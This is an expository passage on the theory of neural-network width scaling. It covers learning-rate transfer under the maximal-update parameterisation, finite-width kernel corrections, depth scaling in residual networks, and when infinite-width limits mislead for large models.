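If training looks the same at every width, the best learning rate should also be the same. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang and others, 2022) tested this, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the result for transformers trained on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as the models grew wider in the standard parameterisation, but stayed nearly constant in the maximal-update parameterisation. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a narrow model, with less compute, and reuse it for a wide one. In the 2022 experiments, wider networks also always outperformed narrower ones under the maximal-update parameterisation.

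If every network in a standard-parameterisation sweep uses the same learning rate, the widest ones may do badly only because that rate is too large for them. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* describes transformers trained on Wikitext-103 in the standard parameterisation, with the same Adam learning rate at every width. The widest hardly learned at all, and performance did not improve steadily with width even among the rest. A best width found in this way would reflect the choice of learning rate.

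The theory does not fully explain why transfer works so well. It describes the limit of infinite width with a fixed amount of data, but the widths of real models are much smaller than their datasets. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at modest widths, long before the loss does. According to Simon and colleagues, recent work suggests that a few properties of the network's curvature and weight matrices settle quickly and largely determine the best learning rate.

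Lauditi and colleagues derived such a result for deep linear networks, with width, input dimension and number of examples growing in fixed proportion. The loss in this setting still depends on width. The kernel's top eigenvalue sets the largest stable learning rate. Under the maximal-update parameterisation, this eigenvalue grows almost identically at every width, so the learning rate transfers between widths even when the losses differ, which it does not do under the NTK parameterisation.

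Using only part of the scaling may not be enough to keep the best learning rate the same across widths. Haas and colleagues tested networks that combine the maximal-update learning rates with the larger initial output weights of the standard parameterisation. When the hidden units change by an amount of order one, these weights make the output change by about √n. Cross-entropy loss keeps training stable, but the best learning rate still varied with width on image datasets. Kosson and colleagues showed experimentally that learning-rate transfer also depends on weight decay.

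### What finite width still costs

A finite network in the maximal-update parameterisation still differs from its infinite-width limit. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) calculated the leading differences. The kernel and the predictions vary between random initialisations with a variance of order 1/n, and their averages differ from the infinite-width values by order 1/n. Ensembling removes the variance but not the difference in the averages.

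In the toy network, finite width both shifts the average final kernel and makes it vary between networks. With a target of 1 and very small steps, the final kernel is √(Θ₀² + 4(1 − f₀²)), where Θ₀ and f₀ are the initial kernel and output. Expanding this for large width n gives an average of about 2.83 − 0.35/n and a standard deviation of about 1.41/√n. At width 100, the average is 0.0035 below its infinite-width value, while the standard deviation between networks is 0.14.

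A small shift in the kernel can nevertheless have a large effect by the end of a long run, because each eigenvalue μ of the kernel enters the training error at time t through a factor e^(−μt). Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.05 at infinite width and 0.05 − 1/n at width n. At width 100, the remaining error is 11% larger than at infinite width by time 10, and 2.7 times as large by time 100. At width 1,000, it is 11% larger only by time 100. Narrow networks would then fall behind late in training, and wider ones would do so later, as on ImageNet and Wikitext-103.

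#### Why averaging narrow networks is not enough

In the digit experiments of Geiger and colleagues, almost all the gain from widening came from lower variance. In the large-scale experiments of *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, however, a single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrower ones. For narrow networks, the shift in the average prediction was much larger than the variance, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. Small ensembles were enough to show this, because an ensemble of three networks already removed most of the variance on ImageNet.

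To find the source of the shift, the researchers examined the average kernel of fully connected networks learning a quadratic function in the kernel regime. Width affected the eigenvectors but hardly changed the eigenvalues. In narrower networks, more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. After training on CIFAR-5m, ResNet-18 models of different widths also had kernels with nearly identical eigenvalues, and the wider models' kernels were slightly better aligned with the target.

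The 1/n calculation does not describe the whole of training. After two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103, the training loss closely followed the form

loss(n) = C n^(−β) + D,

where C, D and β are constants fitted separately for each task. The exponents β differed between the two tasks and were significantly different from 1, the value that the leading correction predicts. By that stage, higher-order corrections must matter, or the expansion must have stopped being useful. The fits do support the existence of a finite limiting loss D, which wider networks approach from above.

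#### Width and depth together

If depth grows along with width, the scaling has to account for both. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running total, so a deep network can become unstable even when its width is scaled correctly. In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) studied residual networks that divide each block's contribution by the square root of the depth L. On CIFAR-10, the difference from the infinite limit shrank roughly as 1/L + 1/n, where n is the width, both before training and after 30 passes through the data. At width 128, deeper networks had lower training and test loss with this scaling, but eventually overfitted without it.

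Dividing each block by L instead of √L also gives a stable infinite-depth limit, but transformers in the two limits converge to qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit is more important to study.

### Where infinite width is too optimistic

Many theorists regard a practical network as a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a computer approximates a smooth curve with a grid of points. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. On this view, finite size usually worsens performance, and people accept this because smaller models need less data, memory and computation. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

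Lee and colleagues observed the peak in CNN-VEC's accuracy in the NTK parameterisation, where widening a network also weakens feature learning, so the peak does not yet count against the hypothesis. It would do so only if it persisted under a scaling that preserves feature learning, with the L2 penalty tuned at each width.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the infinite-width limit may be a poor guide to how well a particular model performs. The usual limit fixes the amount of data and lets the width grow, so the network can fit its training set perfectly. It cannot explain scaling laws, the regular fall in loss as models and datasets grow. Lauditi and colleagues say it describes wide convolutional networks well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but is "overly optimistic" when the dataset is large relative to the model.

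Their measurements of weight matrices show where the description holds. The singular values of a random matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, fill a continuous range called the bulk. In the infinite-width theory with a fixed amount of training, learning leaves the bulk unchanged and pushes a few singular values out of it. Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved this way after thousands of steps, and those of width 256 closely resembled those of width 2,048.

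The bulk itself changed shape in a ResNet-18 of width 256 trained on ImageNet, and in GPT-style language models with widths from 192 to 1,536 trained on 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the cause is the large number of outputs. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 here, far more than its width. Each output can add its own direction to the weight updates, so learning is no longer confined to a few directions.

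They reproduced the effect in a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its width, but could analyse only a single training step. In that model, the top eigenvalue can still stabilise as the width grows, so learning rates might transfer across widths even when the bulk of the eigenvalues changes. No comparable theory exists yet for nonlinear networks with large amounts of data and many outputs.

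### Large models trained today

According to Haas and colleagues, engineers mostly train large models in the standard parameterisation, with a single learning rate that they tune for each model size. These models can keep learning features as they widen because they use cross-entropy loss with large learning rates, so their success does not conflict with the NTK theorems.

The kernel predictor is the wrong reference point for these models. A feature-learning limit is closer, but a language model trained on trillions of tokens may still be far from it. The transformers trained on Wikitext-103 needed a width of about 4,000 to get close to this limit in a single pass through a much smaller dataset, and the required width grew with the length of training. GPT-3, released in 2020, has a width of 12,288. At such sizes, extra width can still lower the loss by reducing variance and improving the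 average prediction.

The consistency experiments compared widths after the same number of training steps, but a wider model needs more computation for each step. If total computation is fixed, a wider model must train on less data, so a finite width can perform best even when every increase in width would help at a fixed number of steps.
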